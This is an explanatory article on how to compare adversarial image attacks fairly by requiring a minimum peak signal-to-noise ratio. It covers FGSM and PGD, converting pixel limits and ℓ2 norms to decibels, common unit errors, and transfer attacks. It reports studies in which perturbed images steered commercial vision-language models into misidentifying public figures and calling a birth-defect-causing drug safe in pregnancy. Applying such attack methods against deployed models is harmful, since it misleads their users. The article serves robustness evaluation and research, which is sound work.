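# Setting the strength of image attacks by a minimum peak signal-to-noise ratio

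## Image attacks, their strength, and what PSNR measures

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, computed to make a model give a wrong or chosen output. Researchers use these perturbations to test image classifiers, which assign a label to an image, and vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in ordinary text. An attack is a procedure for computing perturbations. Most attacks have a setting, the attack strength, that controls how much they may change the image. A higher setting usually fools the model more often but also distorts the image more, so comparing two attacks fairly requires holding both to the same limit on distortion. One such limit is a minimum peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). PSNR measures distortion in decibels, and engineers use it mainly to judge image compression.

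### One picture, one classifier

In the best-known example, a classifier labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. With a faint pattern of noise added, the photograph still looks like the same panda to a person, but the classifier labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, a review for radiologists that reprints the pictures.

The example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attacked GoogLeNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs. An ordinary digital picture has three colour values per pixel (red, green and blue), each a whole number from 0 to 255. The attack changed the panda picture's colour values by about one level, the smallest change an 8-bit image can store.

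Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such a small change is enough by first considering a classifier that multiplies each colour value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker moves every value by ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. With n values and weights of average size m, the sum rises by ε·m·n, so the effect grows with the number of values even though each moves by only ε. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so changing each by one level in this way shifts the sum as much as moving one value of average weight by 150,528 levels. Random noise of the same size has no such effect on average, because its ups and downs cancel. Deep networks are not simple sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

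### FGSM and PGD

To find the right direction for each colour value in a real network, an attacker uses the loss L(θ, x, y), a number that measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on image x when the right answer is y. The gradient of the loss gives, for each colour value, whether the loss rises or falls as that value goes up, and how fast. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) keeps only the sign and takes one step:

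x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here ε is the pixel limit, the largest change the attacker may make to any single colour value. Researchers usually write it as a fraction of 255, so 8/255 allows a change of eight levels up or down. Older work may give it as a decimal on a scale from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, used ε = 0.25, or about 64/255, on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a simple classifier then got 99.9% of the test digits wrong. People can still read digits with that much change because the originals are almost pure black and white, but the same change would be glaring in a photograph.

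FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and then takes the whole step, although the slope may change along the way. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes it as an attack designed to be fast rather than optimal, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that later work found it to underestimate how vulnerable a model is in the worst case. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and recomputes the gradient each time:

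xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The iteration step size α is how far each colour value moves in one iteration. The projection Π then pulls any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to that limit. If a colour value starts at 100, with ε at eight levels and α at two, four iterations in the same direction bring it to 108, and a fifth leaves it there. If the sign then flips, the next iteration brings it back to 106. Halving α would double the number of iterations needed to reach the limit but would not change the limit. Attacks also have to produce a valid picture, so the projection in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), a study of four vision-language models, also keeps colour values within their possible range. A value of 3 can then fall only to 0, however large ε is.

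PGD has become the standard benchmark attack for testing defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). Much of the evidence for using it comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, in which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several small images. The final losses for a given image were close together, with no extreme outliers. An evaluator can therefore attribute the result of a well-run PGD attack to the pixel limit, with less concern that it depended on a lucky starting point. This evidence covers small images and attacks on a model whose gradients the attacker can compute.

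### What counts as success, and how much the attacker knows

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the model gives the output the attacker wants. In an untargeted attack any wrong answer counts, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. The two success rates can differ widely on the same images. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, took photographs of ten public figures and perturbed each one to look to a model like each of the other nine. They showed the 90 images to four widely used vision-language models and asked who was in the picture. With a pixel limit of 8/255, the models failed to name the right person in 84.4% to 95.6% of cases. They named the person the attacker had chosen in 22.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 54.4% (Grok 4.2) of cases.

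The attacker's access to the model matters as much as the goal. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box when the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and parameters. FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks in their plain form because they need the model's gradients. An attacker without that access can use a transfer attack, which computes the perturbation on another model in the hope that it also works on the target. Transfer attacks usually succeed less often. In the MNIST tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, one type of network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits made with its own gradients, and 40.9% of those made with another network of that type that had been trained against such attacks.

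The attacks by Zhang and colleagues are all transfer attacks. They ran PGD for 15,000 iterations on several public CLIP models, which turn pictures and sentences into lists of numbers that are similar when the pictures or sentences are related. Each iteration moved the attacked picture's numbers closer to the target's. They then submitted the result to commercial systems whose weights they had never seen. Strong transfer between models seems to them to require larger perturbations, so a limit on distortion is likely to constrain these attacks more than attacks in white-box tests.

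### From squared errors to decibels

A perturbation is a long list of changes, and there are several ways to boil it down to one number. Take an image with only four colour values:

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52 | 180 | 97 | 230 |
| Attacked | 53 | 179 | 100 | 225 |
| Change | +1 | −1 | +3 | −5 |
| Squared change | 1 | 1 | 9 | 25 |

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change, here 5, and the pixel limit ε caps it. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, here √36 = 6.

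The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared changes, 36/4 = 9. Its square root, the root mean square error (RMSE), is 3, which brings the figure back to the scale of colour levels. PSNR compares the RMSE with the highest value a colour can have:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / RMSE) = 20 · log₁₀(255 / 3) ≈ 38.6 dB

Some papers use the equivalent form 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE), and *Reversible Attack based on Local Visual Adversarial Perturbation* (2021) gives both forms. For a colour picture, the average runs over all three values of every pixel. Higher PSNR means less change. If every change in the example were twice as large, the RMSE would be 6 and the PSNR about 32.6 dB. If nothing changed, the RMSE would be zero and the PSNR infinite.

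PSNR comes from lossy compression, which discards some of a picture to save space, as JPEG does. An engineer who still has the original can subtract the compressed picture from it to find the error. The original is the "signal", the error is the "noise", and the "peak" is the highest possible colour value, regardless of how bright the particular picture is. Typical values for lossy compression of 8-bit images lie between 30 and 50 dB. Someone evaluating an attack also has both the original and the altered picture, and can use the same formula. However, even for compression, PSNR is an imperfect guide to what people notice.

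### Why a success rate needs a distortion figure

*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) states that a larger ε in FGSM makes misclassification more likely but also makes the perturbation easier for a person to detect. An attack that is allowed to change the image more will nearly always appear more successful. A success rate of 80%, reported without the attack's strength, could therefore come from a clever attack or from a crude one allowed to make large changes.

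In an experiment from *Almost for Free* (Warnecke and Rieck, 2026), an attack based on edge detection had no general advantage over random noise at equal PSNR. Warnecke and Rieck ran a classic edge-detection filter over each picture, multiplied the result by a strength factor and subtracted it from the picture. Raising the factor increased the attack's success and lowered the PSNR, which, taken alone, suggests that networks are especially sensitive to edges. At each strength, they then searched for an amount of random noise that gave the same PSNR. The noise did better than the edge filter on VGG-13, equally well on ResNet-50 and slightly worse on Inception-V3. They advise caution with this comparison, since noise alters every pixel and the edge filter alters only a small part of the picture.

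A common limit is one of several things that two attacks must share. *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* (2022), on models that estimate motion between video frames, calls attacks fully comparable when they have identical targets, norms and bounds. With PSNR as the bound, the procedure is as follows:

The evaluator fixes the images, the models and the attacker's goal, and chooses a PSNR threshold, the lowest average PSNR an attack may have. The evaluator then runs each attack at every setting on a strength grid, a list of strengths from weak to strong, and records the average PSNR and attack success rate at each setting. For each attack, the evaluator selects the strongest setting whose average PSNR is at or above the threshold, then compares the success rates at the selected settings and reports the PSNR beside each rate.

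Warnecke and Rieck did something close to this in a second experiment, where they trained small filters to fool a network. They could not aim for a given PSNR directly, so they trained filters under many penalties on filter size, chose 20 dB after looking at the pictures, and compared the filters closest to it. On VGG-13, the trained filters reached 56% success with only 100 training images, against 27% for the edge filter. One filter gave 19.9 dB and another 20.3 dB, and Warnecke and Rieck suspect that this gap explains the first filter's slight lead over the second. A strict minimum of 20 dB would have excluded the first filter.

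The procedure assumes that more distortion makes an attack more successful, but this assumption can fail. *Increased-confidence adversarial examples for deep learning counter-forensics* (2020) considers the most direct use of PSNR, which is to keep iterating until the image reaches a PSNR limit. In preliminary experiments, a lower PSNR did not always produce a stronger attack, and the study switched to a stopping rule based on the model's confidence in the wrong answer. This is a good reason to record the success rate at every setting on the grid, not just the selected one.

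### Strength in attacks on current systems

Results against recent commercial models still depend on attack strength. When Zhang and colleagues varied the pixel limit in their test with public figures, targeted success was close to zero for all four models at 4/255 and much higher at 16/255. They chose 8/255 to balance success and picture quality. Someone testing only at 4/255 could have concluded that these models resist being steered to a chosen identity.

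The near-zero result applies only to that task, though. In another test by the same team, a limit of 4/255 was enough to make most of six models stop recommending an Apple Watch, because they mistook it for a toy made of candy. Pictures of medicine boxes needed 32/255, probably because the models read the printed text so well. At that limit, five of six models said in all five attempts that an acne drug that causes birth defects was safe in pregnancy. That result can't be ranked against the 54.4% for faces at 8/255, because both the task and the permitted distortion differ.

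A fixed pixel limit also doesn't determine how visible the change is. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are not fully imperceptible, especially in high-resolution pictures, and report that visibility at 8/255 varies considerably from one image to another. Their evidence for this variation is weaker than it appears, because they made the picture they cite as barely altered, the Apple Watch, at 4/255. The picture they cite as more visibly altered is a screenshot of a newspaper article, and such pages are mostly blank background. This is consistent with *VIP* (2025), a study of attacks that hide parts of a picture from vision-language models, which observes that perturbations tend to show more in flat regions than in textured ones.

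## Converting decibels into pixel changes and norm limits

A PSNR threshold is in decibels, but attacks set their strength in other units. PGD usually limits the change to each pixel, while other attacks, including some versions of PGD, limit the ℓ2 norm of the change. An evaluator has to convert between these units to see which settings can meet a threshold. The conversion is exact for the ℓ2 norm. A pixel limit only determines the lowest possible PSNR, and the PSNR of real attacks is higher by anywhere from a fraction of a decibel to many decibels.

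### PSNR and the ℓ2 norm

Write δ for the perturbation of an image with n colour values. The squared changes add up to the square of the ℓ2 norm, so the mean squared error is ‖δ‖₂² / n. Taking the square root gives

RMSE = ‖δ‖₂ / √n

and putting this into the definition of PSNR gives

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 · √n / ‖δ‖₂)

In the earlier example with four colour values, the ℓ2 norm was 6, so the RMSE is 6/√4 = 3, as before. Attack code usually stores colours on a scale from 0 to 1. The peak is then 1 and the factor of 255 disappears:

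PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(√n / ‖δ‖₂)

Solving for the norm gives the ℓ2 limit that corresponds to a wanted PSNR:

‖δ‖₂ = √n · 10^(−PSNR/20)

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values, three per pixel, so √n ≈ 388. If the values range from 0 to 1, a minimum of 30 dB limits the L2 norm of the change to 388 × 0.0316 ≈ 12.3, and a minimum of 40 dB limits it to 388 × 0.01 ≈ 3.9. Multiplying these limits by 255 converts them to the 0 to 255 scale.

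These formulas don't depend on the original image, so a dark photograph and a bright one have the same PSNR if their perturbations have the same ℓ2 norm and they have the same number of colour values. Kuznetsov, Aistov and Koroteev (2025) derive this result in *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations* and use the inverse formula to set the strength of an attack. They used PGD to raise the scores of single frames on VMAF, an automatic measure of video quality. They converted a minimum PSNR to an ℓ2 limit and kept PGD within it, so no frame could fall below the minimum. At 40 dB, one frame scored 134, although VMAF scores normally go no higher than 100.

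In *Multiple Perturbation Attack*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2022) obtained measurements that closely match the formula. They ran two ℓ2 attacks with a limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32 by 32 colour images, so n = 3,072 and the formula gives 20 · log₁₀(55.43 / 0.5) = 40.895 dB. They measured 40.894 dB for both attacks on both collections. SSIM, a similarity measure based on local structure, varied slightly between the same attacks because it depends on the picture.

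PSNR loses this independence if the peak is the image's own highest value instead of the highest possible value. Tran and colleagues print the formula with the image's own peak, and they remark that the difference rarely matters because most pictures contain a white pixel. For a picture whose brightest value is 200, their formula would give a PSNR 20 · log₁₀(255/200) ≈ 2.1 dB lower than a fixed peak of 255 would. Their identical results suggest that their code used a fixed peak.

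The plain signal-to-noise ratio always depends on the image. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) defines it as the ℓ2 norm of the image divided by that of the perturbation. A minimum for this ratio therefore allows a smaller perturbation on a dark picture than on a bright one, while a minimum PSNR allows the same on both.

### One norm at different resolutions

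Because n is in the formula, an ℓ2 limit has no fixed meaning in decibels until the size of the image is known:

| Image | Colour values (n) | ℓ2 norm at 30 dB | ℓ2 norm at 40 dB | PSNR at an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 35.0 dB |
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 1.75 | 0.55 | 40.9 dB |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 12.3 | 3.88 | 57.8 dB |
| 1024 × 1024, colour | 3,145,728 | 56.1 | 17.7 | 71.0 dB |

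(Norms are on the 0 to 1 scale.)

A larger image spreads the same total change over more values, so each value changes less. Going from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels multiplies the number of values, n, by 49, which raises the PSNR by 10 · log₁₀ 49 ≈ 16.9 dB.

Image size matters when an evaluator reuses an ℓ2 limit on another dataset. For ImageNet, Tran and colleagues halved their ℓ2 limit to 0.25, following common benchmark settings. Halving the limit alone would raise the PSNR by 6 dB, but because ImageNet's photographs are much larger, it rose by almost 23 dB, to 63.7 dB. The RMSE is then about a sixth of a colour level. PGD with this limit lowered one defended ImageNet classifier's accuracy only from 74.8% to 72.7%, whereas PGD with the CIFAR-10 limit lowered another classifier's from 92.9% to 74.9%. The limit can't explain the whole contrast, because the classifiers and images also differ,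 but the contrast isn't evidence that ImageNet models resist ℓ2 attacks better.

The formula gives 63.8 dB for a 224 by 224 image, while the measured value is 63.7 dB. Adding 0.00000001 to the mean squared error, a common way to avoid division by zero, would explain this gap and the much smaller one on CIFAR. This addition has little effect at 30 or 40 dB but becomes noticeable above 60 dB.

The ℓ2 limit has to grow with √n to keep the PSNR fixed across image sizes. *When cheap gradients fail* (2026), a study of attacks on quantum classifiers, follows this rule by setting the limit to κ√d, where d is the number of input values and κ is the change allowed per value. One reason it gives is that the typical ℓ2 norm of random noise of fixed strength also grows with √d. Here κ is the RMSE, so κ = 0.01 gives a PSNR of 40 dB for an image of any size.

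### The lowest PSNR under a pixel limit

With a pixel limit ε, no colour value moves by more than ε, so no squared change exceeds ε². The average of the squared changes can't exceed ε² either, and the RMSE is at most ε. Therefore

PSNR ≥ 20 · log₁₀(255 / ε)

with ε counted in colour levels. The two sides are equal only when every colour value in the image moves by exactly ε. This floor does not depend on image size, because both the largest possible ℓ2 norm, ε√n, and the norm allowed at a given PSNR grow with √n.

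| Pixel limit | On the 0 to 1 scale | Lowest possible PSNR | PSNR if changes spread evenly from −ε to ε | Largest ℓ2 norm, 224 × 224 colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.0039 | 48.1 dB | 52.9 dB | 1.52 |
| 2/255 | 0.0078 | 42.1 dB | 46.9 dB | 3.04 |
| 4/255 | 0.0157 | 36.1 dB | 40.9 dB | 6.09 |
| 8/255 | 0.0314 | 30.1 dB | 34.8 dB | 12.2 |
| 16/255 | 0.0627 | 24.0 dB | 28.8 dB | 24.3 |
| 32/255 | 0.1255 | 18.0 dB | 22.8 dB | 48.7 |

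Each doubling of ε lowers the guaranteed minimum PSNR by 6.02 dB. Zhang and colleagues used a limit of 8/255 for faces, which guarantees just over 30 dB, but needed 32/255 for medicine boxes, which guarantees only 18 dB.

Turning the formula round gives the largest pixel limit that is certain to meet a threshold:

ε = 255 · 10^(−threshold/20)

An attack has a PSNR of at least 30 dB if it changes no pixel value by more than 8.06 levels. The corresponding limits are 4.53 levels for 35 dB and 2.55 for 40 dB. Rounded down to whole levels, limits of 8, 4 and 2 therefore guarantee these minimums without any measurement. An attack with a higher limit may still pass, but the evaluator has to measure its PSNR.

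In the other direction, a minimum PSNR only weakly limits the largest change to any single colour value. Changing one value from 0 to 255 adds 255² to the sum of squared changes. At 30 dB the mean squared error is a thousandth of 255², so one colour value in a thousand can change from 0 to 255 if all the others stay the same. In a 224 by 224 image that is 150 values, enough to turn 50 black pixels white.

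Some researchers match a pixel-limited attack to an ℓ2-limited one by using the largest ℓ2 norm that the pixel limit allows. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), which compares artificial networks with the visual system, pairs a pixel limit of 3/255 with an ℓ2 limit of 5 on 224 by 224 colour images. Before rounding, the ℓ2 limit is 388 × 3/255 ≈ 4.56. The pixel limit guarantees a PSNR of at least 38.6 dB and the rounded ℓ2 limit at least 37.8 dB, so rounding lowered the minimum PSNR of the ℓ2 attack by 0.8 dB.

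### Why measured values lie above the floor

An attack reaches the floor only if it moves every colour value by the full ε. To see how far above the floor it lands, divide each change by ε, square the result, and average over all colour values. If q is this average, then

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / ε) − 10 · log₁₀ q

If every value moves by 80% of the limit, q = 0.64 and the PSNR is 1.9 dB above the floor. If the changes are spread evenly between −ε and ε, their mean square is ε²/3, so q = 1/3 and the PSNR is 4.8 dB above the floor. The gain is a little smaller for stored images, where the changes are whole levels. For example, changes spread evenly over the whole numbers from −8 to 8 have a mean square of 24, which gives a gain of 10 · log₁₀(64/24) ≈ 4.3 dB.

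The share of its limit that PGD uses depends partly on the step size. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of networks that predict share prices from chart images, used ten iterations with a step size of ε/10, starting from the unaltered image. With these settings, a colour value can reach the limit only if the gradient keeps the same sign in all ten iterations. If the sign is opposite in one iteration, the value ends 0.8ε from its original. With larger steps or more iterations, a value can change direction several times and still reach the limit.

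Many attacks leave part of the picture unchanged. If a fraction p of the colour values moves by the full ε and the rest stay the same, then q = p, and the attack's PSNR is −10 · log₁₀ p dB above the floor. Changing half of the values adds 3.0 dB, a tenth adds 10 dB, and a hundredth adds 20 dB. If the changed values also move by less than ε, the two gains add. For example, an attack that changes half of the values by amounts spread evenly between −ε and ε is 3.0 + 4.8 = 7.8 dB above the floor.

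Clipping at black and white has a similar effect, since a value already at 0 can't fall and one at 255 can't rise. MNIST is an extreme case because most of each picture is black. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) reports the size of perturbations on 1,000 MNIST images after clipping. FGSM with a limit of 8/255 should produce an ℓ2 norm of 28 × 8/255 ≈ 0.878 if every value moves. The measured average was 0.666, which corresponds to 32.5 dB, or 2.4 dB above the floor. The absolute changes add up to 58% of the total expected if every value moved by the full limit, and −10 · log₁₀ 0.58 is also 2.4 dB. So clipping appears to have kept about two in five values from changing. Clipping usually matters less in photographs because they have fewer pure black or white areas. Scanned pages and screenshots, with their white backgrounds,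 are closer to MNIST.

Clipping also lowers the norm of ℓ2 attacks. Suppose an attacker wants an RMSE of 4 on four colour values, 2, 100, 250 and 128, and changes them by −4, +4, +4 and −4. The first value can fall only by 2, so the squared changes are 4, 16, 16 and 16. The RMSE is then 3.6, and the PSNR is 37.0 dB instead of 36.1. Scaling up the whole perturbation can restore the RMSE, but more values may then be clipped. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (Rauber and Bethge, 2020) gives an algorithm that finds the right scaling factor without trial and error. Each value's squared change grows in proportion to the square of the factor until the value reaches black or white, and then stays constant. The sum of squared changes is therefore piecewise linear in the square of the factor. The algorithm sorts the points at which values reach black or white, finds the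 linear segment that contains the wanted sum, and calculates the factor from it.

In the example, the three free values must make up the remaining 64 − 4 = 60 in squared change, or 20 each, so each moves by √20 ≈ 4.47 levels. An ℓ2 limit or a PSNR threshold allows this, but a pixel limit of 4 does not.

### Checking the floor against measurements

A measured PSNR below the floor means there is an error in the attack or in the calculation. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (Yao, 2026) tests attacks on detectors that try to tell from the pixels whether a picture is real or AI-generated, and which generator made it. The attack was PGD, run for 40 iterations with steps of ε/4 and five restarts. At ε = 2/255, 45 of 50 attacks succeeded on images that the detector had first classified correctly, and the median PSNR of those 45 was 43.82 dB. That is 1.7 dB above the floor of 42.11 dB and corresponds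 to an RMSE of 1.64 levels out of a possible 2, as one would expect from an attack that takes many large steps and uses most of its limit.

Yao calls this figure a pooled median because the 45 images come from four kinds of attack, such as passing AI pictures off as real ones. It is the median of the individual images' PSNRs, which differs from both the average PSNR and the pooled PSNR, which is computed from the squared error averaged over all images. It also leaves out failed attacks. It still works as a check on the floor, because every image must meet the floor, so their median must too.

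Tran and colleagues measured attacks that come even closer to the PSNR floor. With a pixel limit of 0.03 on the 0 to 1 scale, the floor is 30.5 dB, and the two pixel-limited attacks they ran on CIFAR averaged between 30.8 and 31.3 dB. At half that limit on ImageNet, the same attacks were 0.3 and 0.8 dB above the floor for that limit.

Other methods change few values by nearly as much as their largest change. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a way of altering images that uses a model of what people notice to put the changes mainly in textured areas. Over 10,000 images, the largest change averaged 14.5 levels, for which the floor is 24.9 dB, but the PSNR averaged 43.8 dB. Yao's test gave practically the same PSNR, though no value moved by more than two levels. The gap above the floor can also differ widely between attacks with the same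 pixel limit. When Ismalej and colleagues scaled the gradient so that only its largest entry reached 8/255, the average norm corresponded to 44.7 dB, compared with 32.5 dB for FGSM.

The PSNR floor is a fair planning estimate for PGD and FGSM on photographs, typically within a couple of decibels of the actual value. It is only a lower bound for sparse or locally concentrated attacks, so the evaluator has to measure their PSNR.

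### Errors of scale

Most mistakes in these conversions come from mixing units. They shift every PSNR by the same amount, so the results still look orderly:

| Mistake | Effect on the reported PSNR |
|---|---|
| Changes on the 0 to 1 scale, peak of 255 | 48.1 dB too high |
| Changes in colour levels, peak of 1 | 48.1 dB too low |
| Changes on a −1 to 1 scale, peak of 1 | 6.0 dB too low |
| Changes measured after dividing by a standard deviation of 0.225, peak of 1 | 13.0 dB too low |
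| ℓ2 norm over all three colours, n counted in pixels | 4.8 dB too low |

The errors of 48.1 dB are easy to spot because they turn a true 30 dB into either −18 dB or 78 dB. A value of −18 dB would mean an error larger than the full colour range, and a genuine 78 dB would require, for example, that only one colour value in a thousand had changed, by a single level. It is safest to write pixel limits as fractions of 255, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) does. Writing "ε = 0.03" without a scale is also clear enough, but "ε = 1" could mean one colour level or the entire range.

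Normalised inputs cause errors that are harder to notice. For many networks, the software first subtracts an average μ from the colour values and then divides by a standard deviation σ, often separately for red, green and blue. With σ = 0.225, a typical figure for photographs, a change of 0.01 in the image becomes 0.044 in the network's input. Computing the PSNR from the normalised values with a peak of 1 therefore gives a figure 13 dB too low. Applying the pixel limit directly to the normalised values is the opposite mistake. A limit of 8/255 then allows a change of only 8 × 0.225 = 1.8 levels in the actual image. This raises the PSNR floor from 30.1 to 43.0 dB, and the attack looks much weaker than it would at the stated limit.

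*When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* gives the correct conversion. It divides the pixel limit and the iteration step size by σ, and clips the normalised pixel values to the range from (0 − μ)/σ to (1 − μ)/σ, which corresponds to black and white in the original picture. If σ differs between colours, so does the converted limit. The simplest way to calculate PSNR is to undo the normalisation and compare the two pictures on their original scale.

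The same study includes limits as small as 0.25/255. At that setting, PGD made one network get almost every prediction wrong, although the network was only slightly better than chance before the attack. A limit of a quarter of a level keeps PSNR at or above 60.2 dB, but an 8-bit file can't store such a small change, and rounding to the nearest level restores the original picture exactly. An evaluator studying attacks that can be sent as ordinary image files should round and save the picture first, then measure both PSNR and success on the saved version.

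The last mistake in the table is miscounting n. Kuznetsov and colleagues write the formula for one value per pixel, which is correct for a greyscale or brightness image, but a colour image has three values per pixel. If their inverse formula is applied unchanged to a 224 by 224 colour image, it gives an ℓ2 limit of 7.1 for 30 dB instead of 12.3, which would force the attack to stay at 34.8 dB or above.

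PSNR can also be computed on brightness alone, as is common for video. Brightness is a weighted sum of the colours, usually 0.299 of red, 0.587 of green and 0.114 of blue. If an attack changes all three by the same amount in the same direction, brightness changes by that amount too and the PSNR stays the same. If the three directions are independent, the changes partly cancel, and the PSNR is 3.5 dB higher than over all colour values. In the worst case, they cancel almost completely. For example, raising red by 8 levels and lowering green by 4 throughout a picture changes brightness by only 0.04 levels. The PSNR is then about 75 dB for brightness but 33.9 dB over all colour values. An attacker who only has to meet a threshold on brightness could therefore make large changes in colour that barely lower the measured PSNR.

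Limits in different norms can't be compared by their numerical values alone, even on the same scale. Kuznetsov and colleagues show two attacked frames at about 30 dB, one made with a pixel limit of about 10 levels and the other with an ℓ2 limit of about 10,000. They attribute the stronger visible flaws in the second frame to this difference. But an RMSE of 8 levels over a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels gives an ℓ2 norm of about 11,500, so both limits correspond to roughly the same total error. The flaws are more likely stronger because an ℓ2 limit lets the attack concentrate its changes in a few places, which a limit of 10 levels per value prevents.

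## Why evaluators require a minimum PSNR and not only a shared pixel limit

Most comparisons give every attack the same pixel limit. For transfer attacks on photographs, the usual limit is 16/255, which *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the standard budget. But two attacks with the same limit can distort a picture by very different amounts, and the one that distorts it more may seem more effective for that reason alone.

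### What the pixel limit leaves uncontrolled

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, give the extreme example of one attacker who changes a single pixel and another who changes every pixel by the full limit. In a 224 by 224 picture with a limit of 16/255, the PSNR is at least 71 dB in the first case and 24 dB in the second.

Real attacks differ less in how much they distort images, but the differences are still considerable. Dai and colleagues ran seven attacks at 16/255 and measured average PSNRs from 25.6 to 28.6 dB, or RMSEs of about 13.4 to 9.5 levels. The attack that distorted most had an RMSE about 40% higher than plain PGD, which distorted least. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) also compares seven attacks at 16/255 and reports that they differ in both PSNR and SSIM. The attack that scored best on both measures smooths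 its perturbation, which probably removes much of the fine noise.

The same attack can also have different PSNRs at the same pixel limit. Dai and colleagues modified their attacks so that fewer colour values end up at the limit. This raised the PSNR of a version of PGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, from 26.9 to 29.5 dB. Its average success rate over seven target models and the model used to compute the attack rose from 42.9% to 44.2%. Judged by pixel limit, both versions would be equally strong, although the change reduced the RMSE by about a quarter.

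Some attacks have a second strength setting besides the pixel limit ε. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) describes a momentum attack whose step-size parameter γ controls the trade-off between transfer success and imperceptibility. The success rate climbs as γ rises from 0.25 and levels off at around 47% once γ exceeds 2. An evaluator who fixes only ε therefore hasn't fully set this attack's strength. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, it had the lowest PSNR of the seven attacks.

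### Chen and colleagues' test of transfer attacks

Chen and colleagues wanted to know how much of the difference in transfer success between attacks comes from distortion that the pixel limit does not control. They drew 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet and skipped any that the source model (the model used to compute the attack) already misclassified. They attacked four source models (VGG16, ResNet50, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121) and tested the resulting images on nine other models, including three trained against adversarial examples. They used the average error rate of these nine models as the success rate.

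All seven attacks had a pixel limit of 16 levels and followed the gradient of the loss. They differed in the optimiser, the rule that turns successive gradients into steps. One used plain gradient descent, as PGD does, and two added forms of momentum. Three used optimisers from the Adam family, which adapt the step size for each colour value, and the last used M-SVAG, which adjusts momentum steps for how much the gradients vary. Chen and colleagues stopped each attack when the source model's loss reached the same fixed level, so that no attack could do better just by raising that loss further.

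Transfer success then largely followed RMSE. The Adam family had the highest values of both, and the two momentum attacks had the lowest. Plain gradient descent was the only exception, with a higher RMSE than M-SVAG but lower transfer success. The overall pattern was the same for all four source models.

This is only a correlation, so Chen and colleagues then changed the RMSE deliberately. They added to the loss a term that rewards distance from the original picture, and ran the attacks until the ordinary loss reached the same level as before. RMSE rose, and transfer success rose with it for every attack on every source model. Finally, they stopped all attacks at an RMSE of 15 levels, which is a PSNR of 24.6 dB. For a given source model, almost all the attacks then had nearly the same success rate.

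They also give typical RMSEs for well-known attacks at this pixel limit:

| Attack | RMSE | PSNR (computed) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | about 7 | 20 · log₁₀(255/7) ≈ 31.2 dB |
| PGD with momentum | about 12 | 20 · log₁₀(255/12) ≈ 26.5 dB |
| FGSM | nearly 16 | 20 · log₁₀(255/16) ≈ 24.0 dB |

Chen and colleagues explain that PGD has a low RMSE because its gradients are very large for a few pixels and small for most, whereas FGSM pushes every value to the limit. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports the same difference. PGD changed a good portion of each picture by less than 0.01 on the 0 to 1 scale, so its pictures had a higher average PSNR than those from FGSM. PGD beats FGSM when the attacker has the model's gradients, but FGSM sometimes transfers better, probably because it distorts the picture more than twice as much, according to Chen and colleagues.

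In the main experiment, the momentum attacks had a lower RMSE than plain gradient descent, but in the table their RMSE is much higher. Chen and colleagues do not discuss this difference, but their stopping rule probably explains it. Momentum speeds up an attack, which would then reach the required loss early and stop. If the same attack ran for a fixed number of iterations, as is usual, it would keep pushing pixel values towards the limit.

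PGD's PSNR also varies with how people run it. The 31.2 dB here is 7.2 dB above the floor for a limit of 16/255, and the PGD of Dai and colleagues, at 28.6 dB, is 4.6 dB above it. Yao's PGD, with 40 iterations and large steps, came within 1.7 dB of its floor. So "PGD at 16/255" does not specify how much distortion there is, and the floor is a good estimate of the PSNR only for runs that use most of their limit.

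### How far the result reaches

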